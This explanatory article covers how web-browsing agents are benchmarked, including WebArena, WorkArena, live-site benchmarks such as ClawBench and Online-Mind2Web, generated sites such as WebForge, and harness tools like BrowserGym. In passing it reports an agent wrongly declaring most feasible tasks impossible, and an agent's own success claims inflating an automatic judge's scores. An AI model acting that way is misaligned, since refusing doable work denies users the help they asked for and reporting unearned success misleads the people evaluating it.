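# Evaluating web agents at scale: running many browser benchmarks in parallel, and how far the results can be trusted

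## What is a web agent, and how is one tested?

A web agent is an AI model, together with the code around it, that completes tasks by operating a web browser. A person types an instruction, such as "find the cheapest direct flight on Friday", and the agent opens pages, clicks, fills in forms and reports back. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Such a model only produces text, so the surrounding code, called the scaffold, turns each web page into input for the model and each reply into a click or a keystroke.

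Researchers test web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has an instruction, a defined starting state and a rule for judging the outcome. An episode is one agent's attempt at one task, and the main result is usually the success rate, the share of episodes that pass the rule. Testing a web agent takes more work than testing a chatbot on exam questions, which requires only the questions and an answer key. A web task needs a working website with products, accounts or support tickets in it, and the agent may change that website during an episode.

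### One episode from start to finish

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes two episodes of the same office task, both run through BrowserGym, the team's common interface to several benchmarks. The task was to order six standard laptops from the hardware catalogue on ServiceNow, a cloud platform companies use for IT requests, personnel matters and similar paperwork. The order had to have Adobe Acrobat and Adobe Photoshop ticked and four other programs listed as additional requirements.

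At each step the scaffold sent the model a prompt containing the instruction, a text description of the current page, the permitted actions and a record of the episode so far. The model replied with reasoning and a single action. On the order form, for example, the page description included a menu labelled "Quantity", with the current value 1 and the items 1 to 10. BrowserGym gives every element on a page a short code, so `click('a243')` refers only to the menu item "6". BrowserGym then carried out the action in a real browser and returned the new page, with an error message if the action had failed.

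Both agents had trouble with the form. The agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an error when it tried to tick the Acrobat box, because a text label covering the box blocked the click. It then clicked the label, which worked. The agent running on GPT-4o tried to set the quantity by clicking the menu item "6", but the click failed because the form required a different action, `select_option`. At the next step, the model's reasoning treated the quantity as already set, and the agent ordered one laptop.

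An evaluator, which can be a rule, a program or a model, decides whether an episode succeeded. For ordering tasks on ServiceNow, the evaluator queries the site's database and checks that the order contains the right items, quantities and specifications (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *WorkArena*). Claude's order passed and GPT-4o's did not. One episode each is far too little to rank the two models, but it shows why researchers keep the trajectory, the full record of pages, actions and messages. The success rates here are just 1 and 0, and only the trajectories show that the difference came from one drop-down menu.

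### What the agent receives

There are three common ways to describe a page. The first is the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of nested elements that a browser builds from the page's HTML code. The second is the accessibility tree, a reduced version of the DOM that browsers provide for assistive software such as screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this tree as the subset of the DOM that matters for displaying the page's contents, with each element given by its role (such as a link or a button), its text and its properties. The third is a screenshot of the page.

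The DOM leaves out the least, but it can be enormous. Drouin and colleagues measured ServiceNow pages at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments into which text is split for language models), even after removing scripts and styling. Their scaffold limited GPT-4o to 40,000 tokens and the open model Llama 3 to 8,000, and it cut longer pages from the end to fit, so an element near the bottom of a long page may never have reached the model. The accessibility tree is more compact, but it doesn't show colours, pictures or whether one element covers another. A screenshot shows all of these, but the model then needs a way to specify where to click. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by drawing a numbered box around every element the agent can use, a technique called Set-of-Marks.

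It is hard to predict which format will serve an agent best. When Drouin and colleagues added marked screenshots to their GPT-4o agent, its success rate went from 42.7% to 41.8% on ServiceNow tasks and from 23.5% to 24.0% on WebArena, differences too small to mean much. Those were 2024 models, with weaker vision than current ones. Newer benchmarks tend to offer several formats at once. For example, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) supplies the accessibility tree and a screenshot together, and lets agents request audio transcripts and video frames.

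The list of actions varies less. Agents can generally click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, switch between tabs, go to a URL, and move back and forward. They can identify an element by its screen coordinates or by its ID. IDs are easier for the model because it only has to pick one from a list.

### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The version that Koh and colleagues use has sets of states, actions and observations, and a transition function *T*. A state is everything about the websites at one moment, including databases that no open page displays. If the websites are in state *s* and the agent takes action *a*, the next state is *T*(*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially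 observable" means that the agent receives only an observation, roughly the page in front of it, and has to work out the rest of the state.

An agent that reads an address on one page and needs it three pages later must have some form of memory. Drouin and colleagues point out that BrowserGym does not provide one, so the scaffold has to. The evaluator can directly check parts of the state that the agent cannot see, as it did with the laptop order.

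The model also includes a reward, which Koh and colleagues set to 1 at the final step if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of these rewards over all episodes. Partial success earns no credit, so an agent that orders one correctly configured laptop instead of six scores the same as an agent that never finds the catalogue.

Both Zhou and colleagues and Koh and colleagues assume that *T* is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This is reasonable when one agent works on a private copy of a website, but not when a second agent edits the same records or when someone else runs the site and may change it at any time.

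In WebArena, an agent can end an episode by issuing a stop action with its answer attached, such as the price of a fax machine. Otherwise the harness, the program that launches episodes and records the results, ends the attempt after 30 steps, or earlier if the agent repeats one action more than three times on an unchanged page or produces three invalid actions in a row. These limits save money, but they can also affect whether an agent passes. Drouin and colleagues allowed 15 steps per episode while acknowledging that some of their tasks might need more.

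### How a task is defined

Writing a new task in BrowserGym means writing a setup function and a validation function. In a toy example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, the setup function opens Google's home page and returns the instruction, which asks what year Einstein was born. The validation function runs after every action and checks the latest chat message. Once the agent has sent a message, the episode ends, and the reward is 1 if the message contains "1879" and 0 otherwise.

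Realistic tasks have the same structure, but their setup and validation involve more steps. Setup may log the agent in, create database records and open a particular page. For a WebArena task that asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York, the validation program finds the newest post, checks from its URL that it is in the New York forum, and checks that the text contains the phrase "a car in NYC". Drouin and colleagues describe two further functions. One cleans up whatever the task has created. The other, which is optional, completes the task with a hard-coded script, which gives some assurance that the task is possible.

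Validation rules can be wrong in either direction, and the toy rule already is: it would accept the reply "certainly not 1879".

### Where the tasks take place

The environment is the browser, websites and data an agent uses to carry out a task. Benchmarks differ most in their environments.

The simplest environments are synthetic pages. MiniWoB (2017) consists of toy web pages, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, each with a short written goal, such as ticking certain checkboxes or forwarding an email in a mock inbox. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) added harder variants and called the extended set MiniWoB++. Code inside each page determines whether the agent succeeded, so there is no server to maintain and episodes cannot interfere with one another. But the pages are not realistic, and models that score similarly on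 them can differ widely on more realistic tasks. In the experiments of Drouin and colleagues, Llama 3 came close to GPT-4o on MiniWoB (62.6% against 66.1%) but fell far behind it on ServiceNow (17.9% against 42.7%).

WebArena uses self-hosted sites, which testers run on their own machines. Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked the four most prominent kinds of site, and built one of each from open-source software: a shop with roughly 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and an administration page for an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as an offline Wikipedia. The user accounts include past activity, such as a customer's 35-plus orders over two years, so a task can involve finding out when "I" last bought shampoo. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which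 are sentences with blanks that the researchers filled in by hand. Each site runs in a Docker container, a sealed package of software and data. Testers can reset a site to its starting state by deleting the container and starting a fresh one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

VisualWebArena applies the same approach to tasks that require looking at pictures. Koh and colleagues wrote 910 tasks for WebArena's shop and forum and for a new classified ads site with 65,955 listings. About a quarter of the instructions include an image. For example, the agent may have to find an item similar to what the man in a photograph is wearing.

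WorkArena has 33 basic tasks on ServiceNow, a business platform, using instances that the company hosts in its own cloud and developers can get for free. The tasks include filtering lists, filling in forms with up to 26 fields, reading charts and ordering equipment. A successor, *WorkArena++* (2024), added 682 longer tasks in two levels of difficulty, L2 and L3, and the original set became L1. The laptop order above is an L2 task. WorkArena uses seeds, numbers that fix the random details of a task, such as which product to order, so that one template gives many repeatable variants. The 33 basic tasks yield 19,912 variants.

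*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the open web with 214 questions. The questions came from 53 people, 35 of them specialists in some field, who had needed at least several minutes of browsing to answer them. One question is about early fitness classes near a particular place in New York, so the agent has to find gyms on a map and then read each gym's timetable. Another asks for the highest-rated Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the United States. The answers are spread over 525 pages on 258 websites. Answers can get partial credit: where the right number is 100, an answer of 200 scores about 0.7, and an answer that is off by a factor of ten scores zero. An average score on AssistantBench is therefore not quite a success rate in the sense above.

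*WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) tests models on recorded demonstrations instead of running websites. It contains 2,337 demonstrations on 155 real sites, in which one person gave instructions by chat and another operated the browser. The model receives the situation at one moment and must predict what the human did next. Clicks are scored by how much the chosen element overlaps with the one the human clicked, and typed text by how similar its characters are to the human's. Lù and colleagues rejected success rates because the goal of a conversation shifts as it proceeds. The method is inexpensive to run and perfectly repeatable, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this style of testing marks down an agent for taking a different but equally good route.

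The settings below are those of Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, who ran all of these benchmarks through BrowserGym.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Seeds per task | Step limit | Where the sites run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB(++) | 125 | 5 | 10 | testers' machines, as single pages |
| WebArena | 812 | none | 30 | testers' machines, in Docker |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | none | 30 | testers' machines, in Docker |
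| WorkArena L1 | 33 | 10 | 30 | ServiceNow's cloud |
| WorkArena L2 | 341 | preset selection | 50 | ServiceNow's cloud |
| WorkArena L3 | 341 | preset selection | 50 | ServiceNow's cloud |
| AssistantBench | 214 | none | 30 | open web |
| WebLINX | 31,586 | none | 1 | nowhere (recorded pages) |

A test can have more or fewer episodes than the benchmark has tasks. MiniWoB has 125 tasks, each run with five seeds, for a total of 625 episodes. WorkArena L2 and L3 each come with a selection of 235 episodes. Only the test portions of WebLINX (2,650 tasks) and AssistantBench (181 tasks) count.

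### The first WebArena result

When Zhou and colleagues published WebArena in 2023, their best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. The gap was real, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The agent attempted all 812 tasks, while five computer science graduate students attempted 170, one from each of 170 templates. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the instruction, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the task partly done. People who had never used a software-development platform might well have done worse.

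The agent's score also depended on one sentence in its prompt. WebArena includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a telephone number that the shop does not list, for which the correct response is "N/A". When its prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, the GPT-4 agent declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70% overall. Removing that instruction raised its score to 14.41%.

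Agents have since improved greatly. Kerboua and colleagues report a score of 62.3% for the best ones in November 2026 on WebArena-Pro, a different benchmark with 300 new tasks on 20 self-hosted applications.

### Where a score can go wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark score is the product of a series of stages, each with its own faults, and should not be treated as a direct measure of an agent's ability. For web agents, errors can enter at four stages. The environment can cause them when a shop redesigns its pages or a site blocks the agent with a CAPTCHA. Running the episodes can cause them too, since two agents using the same account at the same time can put goods into each other's shopping carts. The scoring rule may reject a correct answer because of unexpected wording, or accept a wrong one. Finally, the comparison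 between agents may be unfair or rest on too little evidence, as when two agents differ by a few points and one of them was allowed more steps, or had a prompt without the sentence that lowered GPT-4's score by almost three points.

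## Should agents be tested on live websites or on copies?

Testers want a web benchmark whose sites resemble the ones people use, that gives the same agent the same score next month, and to which it is easy to add sites and tasks. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of having all three a trilemma. Live sites, the public websites that testers do not control, are realistic but keep changing. Self-hosted copies stay the same but lack the clutter of the real web. Creating tasks from either takes a lot of manual work.

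Whether to test on live websites or copies depends on what the score is for. A developer checking whether a new version of an agent beats the old one needs sites that stay the same between tests. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book flights needs to know how it handles real airline sites, including those that try to block bots.

### How live sites change under a test

The best evidence on how fast live tasks decay comes from a recheck of Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites, with the pages saved as snapshots. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, sampled 780 of the tasks and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked at all on the live sites. The true rate of decay was probably higher, because they had already excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times.

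A year later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and rejected 47% as invalid or outdated. Their count includes tasks whose recorded solution no longer matches the site, even if an agent could still complete the task by another route, so it doesn't show that expiry quadrupled in a year. Yuan and colleagues cite the 47% as the share of tasks that "expired", which is a stronger claim than the count supports.

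Expired tasks lower scores even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks that still work, and 12% of all tasks have expired since last year's test, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. The measured success rate is then 0.60 × 0.88, or about 53%. A team repeating the test would see a seven-point drop and might blame the model.

Regular maintenance helps keep tasks on live websites usable. Pan and colleagues kept 542 tasks, which they called Mind2Web-Live, and wrote software that replays the recorded solutions and reports any that fail. Over three months, 7 tasks expired and 11 needed new recordings, together about 3% of the total. Each repair took roughly half as much human work as the original annotation.

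OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, shows what such repairs involve, because some of its tasks use live websites. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent some two months on roughly 300 reported problems, 15 months after the first release. The team also moved the tests to cloud machines. Many of the problems, such as vague instructions and overly strict evaluators, were unrelated to websites, but the website problems cover most of the ways a live task can break.

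Some problems came from website redesigns. Speedtest.net removed the CSV export that one task required. Apple changed the URL parameters of its product comparison page, and the car rental site Rentalcars.com changed how its pages load. In the last two cases, an agent could complete the task correctly and still fail, because the evaluator was written for the old version of the site. XLANG Lab rewrote the code that reads the pages, switched some checks from page structure to URLs, accepted approximate URL matches and flagged the tasks most likely to change again.

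Other tasks expired because booking sites only accept dates within a certain window, and venues close or fill up. The team extended booking periods from four months to more than eight, improved how evaluators calculate relative dates, and replaced one reservation site, Albion Basin, with another.

Bot detection caused a third group of failures. The car rental company Budget added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs, after the task was written. Google Search and several shopping sites blocked agents as bots, and connections to the game store Steam timed out because of blocked IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. XLANG Lab sent some traffic through proxies, gave tasks with human verification a single fixed IP address, and replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek. These repairs make the benchmark usable again, but they also remove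 an obstacle that an agent would still face when buying tickets from SeatGeek for a customer.

The tester's location also matters. NBA.com restricted access by region, and sites may choose a language, currency or product range based on where a visitor seems to be. Pan and colleagues ran a GPT-3.5 agent on their 104 test tasks from servers in three countries. It completed 21.2% from Singapore, 16.5% from the United States and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. The gap between Singapore and the United States may be noise, since swapping Chrome for Firefox on the American server raised the score to 20.2%. The lower score from the United Kingdom looks real, because the share of intermediate checkpoints reached was also lower there, at 23.6% compared with 40.2% in the United States.

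Advertisements and pop-ups can disrupt agents and distort measurements. Xue and colleagues found that agents took more steps on failed tasks than on successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. On the scheduling site Doodle, advertising frames reloaded so often that they inflated the recorded number of actions, so *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had to compare agents there by the number of model turns.

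### Online-Mind2Web: 300 tasks on 136 live sites

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they doubted the high scores developers reported. Several agents had reached about 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. To see how hard those tasks were, the team wrote a simple agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

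For the new benchmark, the team took 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, added 34 from Mind2Web-Live and created 75 on popular sites. They removed ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks, and 3% of the hard ones, which take a person at least 11 steps.

The researchers then tested six agents. Each one started on the relevant site and was told not to use Google Search, and at least two people judged every trajectory. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. One of them, Browser Use, had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager. The new tasks were harder, but the scoring also differed. Browser Use's earlier figure came from an automatic judge that tended to count a task as completed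 when the agent reported success.

Those results are from spring 2025, and later ones show how hard it is to measure progress on live sites. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes 22 further evaluations on the same benchmark, with two scaffolds and 12 models. The best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. SeeAct had scored 30.7% in the tests by Xue and colleagues, so newer models probably helped. But the websites may also have changed in the months between the tests, and no one can run the new models on the old pages.

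Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark at 300 working tasks, but two scores reported on it may refer to different sets of tasks.

### ClawBench: purchases that never go through

Most live benchmarks are limited to looking up information, because an agent that completed a shopping task on a live site would make a real purchase. Zhang and colleagues built ClawBench to test the orders, bookings, job applications and long forms that other benchmarks avoid. It has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, based on websites that participants regularly used.

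The benchmark lets agents do every step of a task except the final submission. For each task, a person completes the workflow in a recording browser. An annotator then identifies the HTTP request (the browser's message to the site's server) that would place the order or send the application, and notes its address, type and required fields. When an agent attempts the task, software monitors the outgoing traffic. If a request matches the annotator's description, the software saves its contents and blocks it. All earlier traffic goes through, so the agent searches the real site, logs in and fills the cart.

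In the 153 human runs, the software blocked the final request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation. But it only blocks requests that an annotator has marked, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps, real payments that they could not safely intercept, or mandatory phone codes or identity checks. They also checked the agents' unblocked traffic. Of 177,687 requests of the kinds that can change data, 464 contained words such as "submit" or "checkout", and none of these had completed an irreversible action.

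Smaller side effects remain. One agent created a Doodle account while making a poll. Another was supposed to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow but ended up with a contact message on a different site, viewit.ca, where a blocking rule written for Zillow would not apply.

The best of the eight models tested in spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1%, GLM-5 24.2% and GPT-5.4 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model passed. Newer models have appeared since, and some of the scores are a poorer measure of skill with websites than they seem. In at least half of GPT-5.4's runs, the browser's log contains no web requests, so many of its attempts ended before it had reached a site.

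The scores also depend more on judgement than the blocking method might suggest. They imply about 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block. The rules allow a pass without a captured request if the agent has finished every earlier step and something stops it at an accepted end point. At least about 104 passes must therefore depend on an LLM judge's reading of the trajectory, without a captured request to check.

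Conversely, a captured request does not prove that the agent succeeded. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the software intercepted a preliminary checkout request while the agent was still typing the street address, and the judge correctly failed that run.

Bot detection was the most common problem in a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, affecting eight of them. Seven runs stopped just before the final submission, and five got stuck at login or sign-up. GLM-5's attempt at the Zillow task is typical. The site showed a "Press & Hold" test to confirm that the visitor was human. The agent held the button down, tried to open the rental page directly and simulated touches with code, but nothing worked. It then moved to viewit.ca, typed "Toronto downtown" and stopped. A prospective user would want to know that this agent could not use Zillow, but the run is almost no evidence of how well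 the model can choose a flat.

Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench thus measure different parts of the live web. Xue and colleagues removed heavily protected sites, so their scores show how agents perform on sites they can access. Zhang and colleagues kept many such protected sites, so their scores depend on both the agent's ability and how strictly each site blocks bots. If a site tightened its defences, ClawBench scores could fall even if the agents stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that runs cannot be repeated exactly, and they store video, screenshots and network traffic so that others can at least check what happened. They ran each model only once per task because cost limited the number of repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for the whole set.

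### What copies offer, and what they lack

The simplest copy is a saved page, but a test by Pan and colleagues gives good reason not to rely on it. They tested MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's snapshots, and GPT-4 on 40 tasks. On the saved pages, MindAct predicted 44.3% of the individual steps correctly and GPT-4 predicted 28.4%. On the live sites a year later, MindAct reached 25.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. MindAct fell from best to worst, though the two measures differ and the sample is small.

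A working copy, such as the self-hosted shop in WebArena, avoids the biggest weakness of saved pages because agents can explore it freely. They can buy, post and delete there without affecting anyone, a reset undoes their changes, and the evaluator can check the database directly, as it did with the laptop order. On a live site, testers usually have to infer the outcome from URLs and screenshots. Pan and colleagues defined checkpoints that every successful attempt must pass, but reaching the last one was enough to confirm completion in only 46 of their 104 test tasks.

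AI can now write websites, which weakens the usual objection that copies cover too few sites. WebArena has a handful, compared with 136 in Online-Mind2Web. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes MiniWeb, a set of 65 interconnected sites that a coding agent built from written specifications and people reviewed and corrected. Building the sites took about a month, with six annotators working eight hours a week, and writing the 369 tasks took about three months. Together, the sites hold about 4 million records. Each session stores its changes separately, so many agents can start from the same state at once.

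There is also some evidence that training on such copies helps agents on other sites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on short exercises from MiniWeb and paired it with a planner that splits tasks into steps. Success rose by 19.4 points on MiniWeb sites unseen in training, and by 16.1 points on Online-Mind2Web, without any training on that benchmark. So the copied sites have a good deal in common with real ones, but these gains don't show whether copies rank agents in the same order as live sites.

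The other objections are harder to answer by adding more sites. Copies rarely have bot detection, advertisements or cookie banners, which makes them easier than the web in ways unrelated to the task. They also become outdated, since an agent will get the same score on an unchanged copy in five years even though real shops may look quite different by then.

### TimeWarp: one site in six designs

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) lets testers control the age of a website's design. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs modelled on different periods of the web using historical snapshots from the Internet Archive. The articles, products and goals stay the same across designs, so 231 goals yield 1,386 tasks. Older designs may put the search box at the bottom of the page or leave out the table of contents. The version modelled on today's web has search icons, busier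 pages and, in the shop, pop-up advertisements, one of which disrupted an agent's purchase.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks whatever the design. Agents' scores varied more between designs, especially for agents that relied on screenshots. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, scored between 2.6% and 21.4% when working from marked screenshots, depending on the design. When it read the page's HTML instead, its scores ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%, probably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code.

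Training an agent on a single design can make it perform worse on others. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on the oldest version, and its success rate fell steadily as the designs became newer, from 23.0% on the oldest to 9.7% on the one closest to today's web. Before this training, it had scored 18.8% on that last design. When trained on five versions, the model scored 29.7% on a sixth it had not seen.

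The models tested were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and scored low throughout, so the size of the effect may be different for the strongest current agents. But the method works for any agent, and it exposes a weakness that a test on one fixed design cannot detect. For example, an agent tuned on WebArena's shop may have learned that shop's layout as well as how to shop.

### WebForge: websites made to order

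Yuan and colleagues go further by automating the whole process, without human annotation. Their system, WebForge, uses four AI agents to create and check each task. The first plans the task and a website for it, at a chosen level of difficulty. The second builds the site, using real images, product details and news text from the web. The third looks for faults and adds disturbances such as pop-up advertisements, cookie banners and slow loading. The fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser and rejects the task if this does not produce the expected answer within 50 actions.

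In one published example, the agent has to book a wedding. It must read a colour-coded price calendar and a chart of when the roses bloom to find 16 May, the only Saturday in May 2026 that is affordable and when the roses are in full bloom. The agent must then book for 80 guests with premium catering and report the confirmation code and the total of $11,440, which includes a 10% fee that only one page mentions.

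The site does much of the scoring. In tasks that involve actions, it computes a code from what the agent has done, and wrong actions can produce a code that looks plausible but is incorrect. The evaluator only has to compare the agent's final answer with the correct one.

Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed the final check. In a smaller trial without the plan's second draft and the fault-finding agent, only 51.4% passed. Yuan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations on the finished benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 75.9%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 69.9%. On the hardest third of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.0%.

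The table below lists the best published results on these benchmarks. The results come from different years and models and use different scoring rules, so the last column doesn't show which benchmark is hardest.

| Benchmark | Sites | Tasks | Best result in its paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live | 300 | 61.3% (Operator) |
| ClawBench | 144 live | 153 | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
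| MiniWeb | 65 self-hosted | 369 | 54.7% (Qwen3.5-9B, untrained) |
| TimeWarp | 3 self-hosted, in 6 designs | 1,386 | 37.7% (Qwen-3 4B, after training) |
| WebForge-Bench | one generated site per task | 934 | 75.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

### Does WebForge escape the trade-off?

Yuan and colleagues say WebForge resolves the trilemma. Their claim is strongest on repeatability, because each site is a folder of static files that a tester opens in a browser, and the browser stores the cart or form entries. There is no server to reset, no shared account and no outside company that can redesign the page.

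The claim about scale holds for the number of tasks but is less certain for their quality. WebForge can produce new tasks without annotators, but it relies on an AI agent to decide which ones are sound. The 301 easiest tasks include 15 that none of the 14 configurations solved. Some of these may be harder than their ratings indicate, and others may be faulty despite having passed the agent's check.

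The results may also be biased toward the model families used to write the tasks. In the wedding example, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the task and Claude 4.5 Opus revised it, and models from those two families took the top places. They may have been the best models available, but a set of tasks written by other models would be a useful check.

The claim falls short on realism. WebForge is more like the real web than a copy without pop-ups, but it still leaves out much of what makes live testing difficult. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that static sites cannot reproduce live prices and availability, several users editing at once, or lasting changes to a server's database. Their shops have tens or hundreds of products, while a real one may have millions. The disturbances they name do not include bot detection, the most frequent obstacle in the ClawBench sample.

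These omissions would matter less if WebForge ranked agents in the same order as tests on live sites do, but the evidence for that is thin. Yuan and colleagues did not formally study the correlation. They point out that a separate benchmark from the company Browser Use also placed Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet second and a GPT-5 model third. But three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the two benchmarks tested different versions of GPT-5.

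ClawBench's results hint that rankings on generated sites may not hold on live ones. On WebForge, Gemini 3 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by almost nine points. On ClawBench's live sites, Gemini 3 Flash passed 19.0% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 9.8%, partly because many of the Pro model's runs hit the 30-minute limit. The two benchmarks used different Pro versions and scaffolds, so this does not refute WebForge. A proper test would run a dozen or more agents, each with an unchanged scaffold, on both kinds of site in the same week and compare the two rankings. Until someone does that, WebForge scores are good evidence of which agent handles generated sites better, but weaker evidence of which one to trust with a real booking.

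## How can one program run many different benchmarks?

Comparing a dozen agents on several benchmarks in the same week is largely a software problem, because each benchmark has its own installation, page format, list of actions and scoring code, and someone has to connect every agent to each benchmark. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week.

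*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) compares what four popular benchmarks require. WebArena needs a virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) with a set of websites that all its tasks share. SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing software, needs a fresh container for every task. OSWorld needs a whole desktop operating system and more than 20 GB of memory per agent. GAIA, a set of research questions, provides files but no tools, so testers must supply a search engine and PDF reader.

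Without a common interface, testers need a separate adapter for every pair of agent and benchmark, so running ten agents on six benchmarks takes 60 adapters. A shared interface reduces this to one adapter per agent and one per benchmark, or 16 in all.

### BrowserGym: one page format, one set of commands

BrowserGym applies this idea to web benchmarks. Its interface follows OpenAI Gym, a 2016 library that gave researchers a standard way to connect a learning program to a game or simulation. The harness calls `reset` to start an episode and get the first observation. It then calls `step` with each action and receives the next observation, the reward and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended.

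The observation has the same fields on every benchmark. It contains the instruction and chat messages, the addresses and titles of all open tabs, any error from the last action, and the current page as a DOM, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Each page element has a short code, the coordinates of its bounding box, and a visibility value from 0 to 1. The coordinates match the screenshot's pixels, so a scaffold can draw numbered boxes on any page without benchmark-specific code.

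The scaffold determines how much of this the model receives. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues note that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens and raw HTML can exceed a million. Their toolkit therefore includes a function that shortens a prompt part by part until it fits, for example by dropping old steps or cutting the page from the bottom. Simply cutting off the end of the prompt would usually remove the examples that show the model how to reply.

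At the lowest level, an action in BrowserGym is Python code that controls the browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. To upvote a forum post this way, the model has to find the right form in the page's structure and then the button inside it. Letting a model run arbitrary code is also a security risk. By default, BrowserGym instead offers a fixed set of commands such as `click("169")`, and a function called the action mapping translates each command into Playwright code. The mapping also generates the description of the commands for the prompt. Researchers can test a different set of commands by replacing the mapping, without changing the benchmarks.

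When a command fails, BrowserGym catches the error and puts the message into the next observation, so the episode continues and the model can try something else, as Claude's agent did with the blocked Acrobat checkbox.

Some differences between benchmarks are deliberate, and BrowserGym records these as metadata. For each benchmark, the metadata lists the tasks and their categories, a default split into training and test tasks, and the order in which to run the tasks if one could interfere with another. It also includes suggested settings for the command set, number of seeds and step limit, based on the benchmark creators' recommendations. For instance, MiniWoB tasks use a single tab, so the suggested command set for MiniWoB has no command for opening a new one.

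### AgentLab: experiments with thousands of episodes

BrowserGym provides the environment for one episode, and its companion package AgentLab manages experiments with thousands of episodes. A tester chooses a benchmark and one or more agents, and AgentLab combines them into an object called a Study. Defining and starting a Study takes only a few lines of Python.

AgentLab saves the Study and the software versions in use to disk, and divides the Study into episodes, one for each combination of agent, task and seed. Testing six agents on MiniWoB alone takes 3,750 episodes. Worker processes, which are copies of the program running side by side, then run the episodes and save the trajectories. The number of workers that can run at once depends on the benchmark and the model provider.

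To find out why an episode failed, a tester can open it in AgentXRay, AgentLab's viewer. For each step, it shows the page as the agent received it, the exact prompt, the action and the time taken. This works well for a single episode, but nobody can read thousands of trajectories this way.

### Telling crashes from failures

In a large experiment, some episodes stop early for reasons unrelated to the agent. A server may stop responding, a software library may have a rare bug, or a model provider may reject requests that exceed its rate limit. AgentLab relaunches such episodes up to three times. A tester can also reload a Study later, find the incomplete episodes and rerun them.

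A harness that doesn't relaunch crashed episodes will produce the wrong success rate, whether it counts crashes as failures or leaves them out. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are short and half are long. An agent completes 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones when nothing crashes, so its true success rate is 50%. But 2% of the short episodes and 14% of the long ones crash, because longer episodes have more time for something to go wrong. If the harness counts crashes as failures, the agent scores 47.8%. If it leaves out the crashed episodes, the agent scores 52.0%, because more long episodes than short ones are excluded, and the agent does worse on long tasks. Relaunching every crashed episode until it finishes brings the expected score back to 50%.

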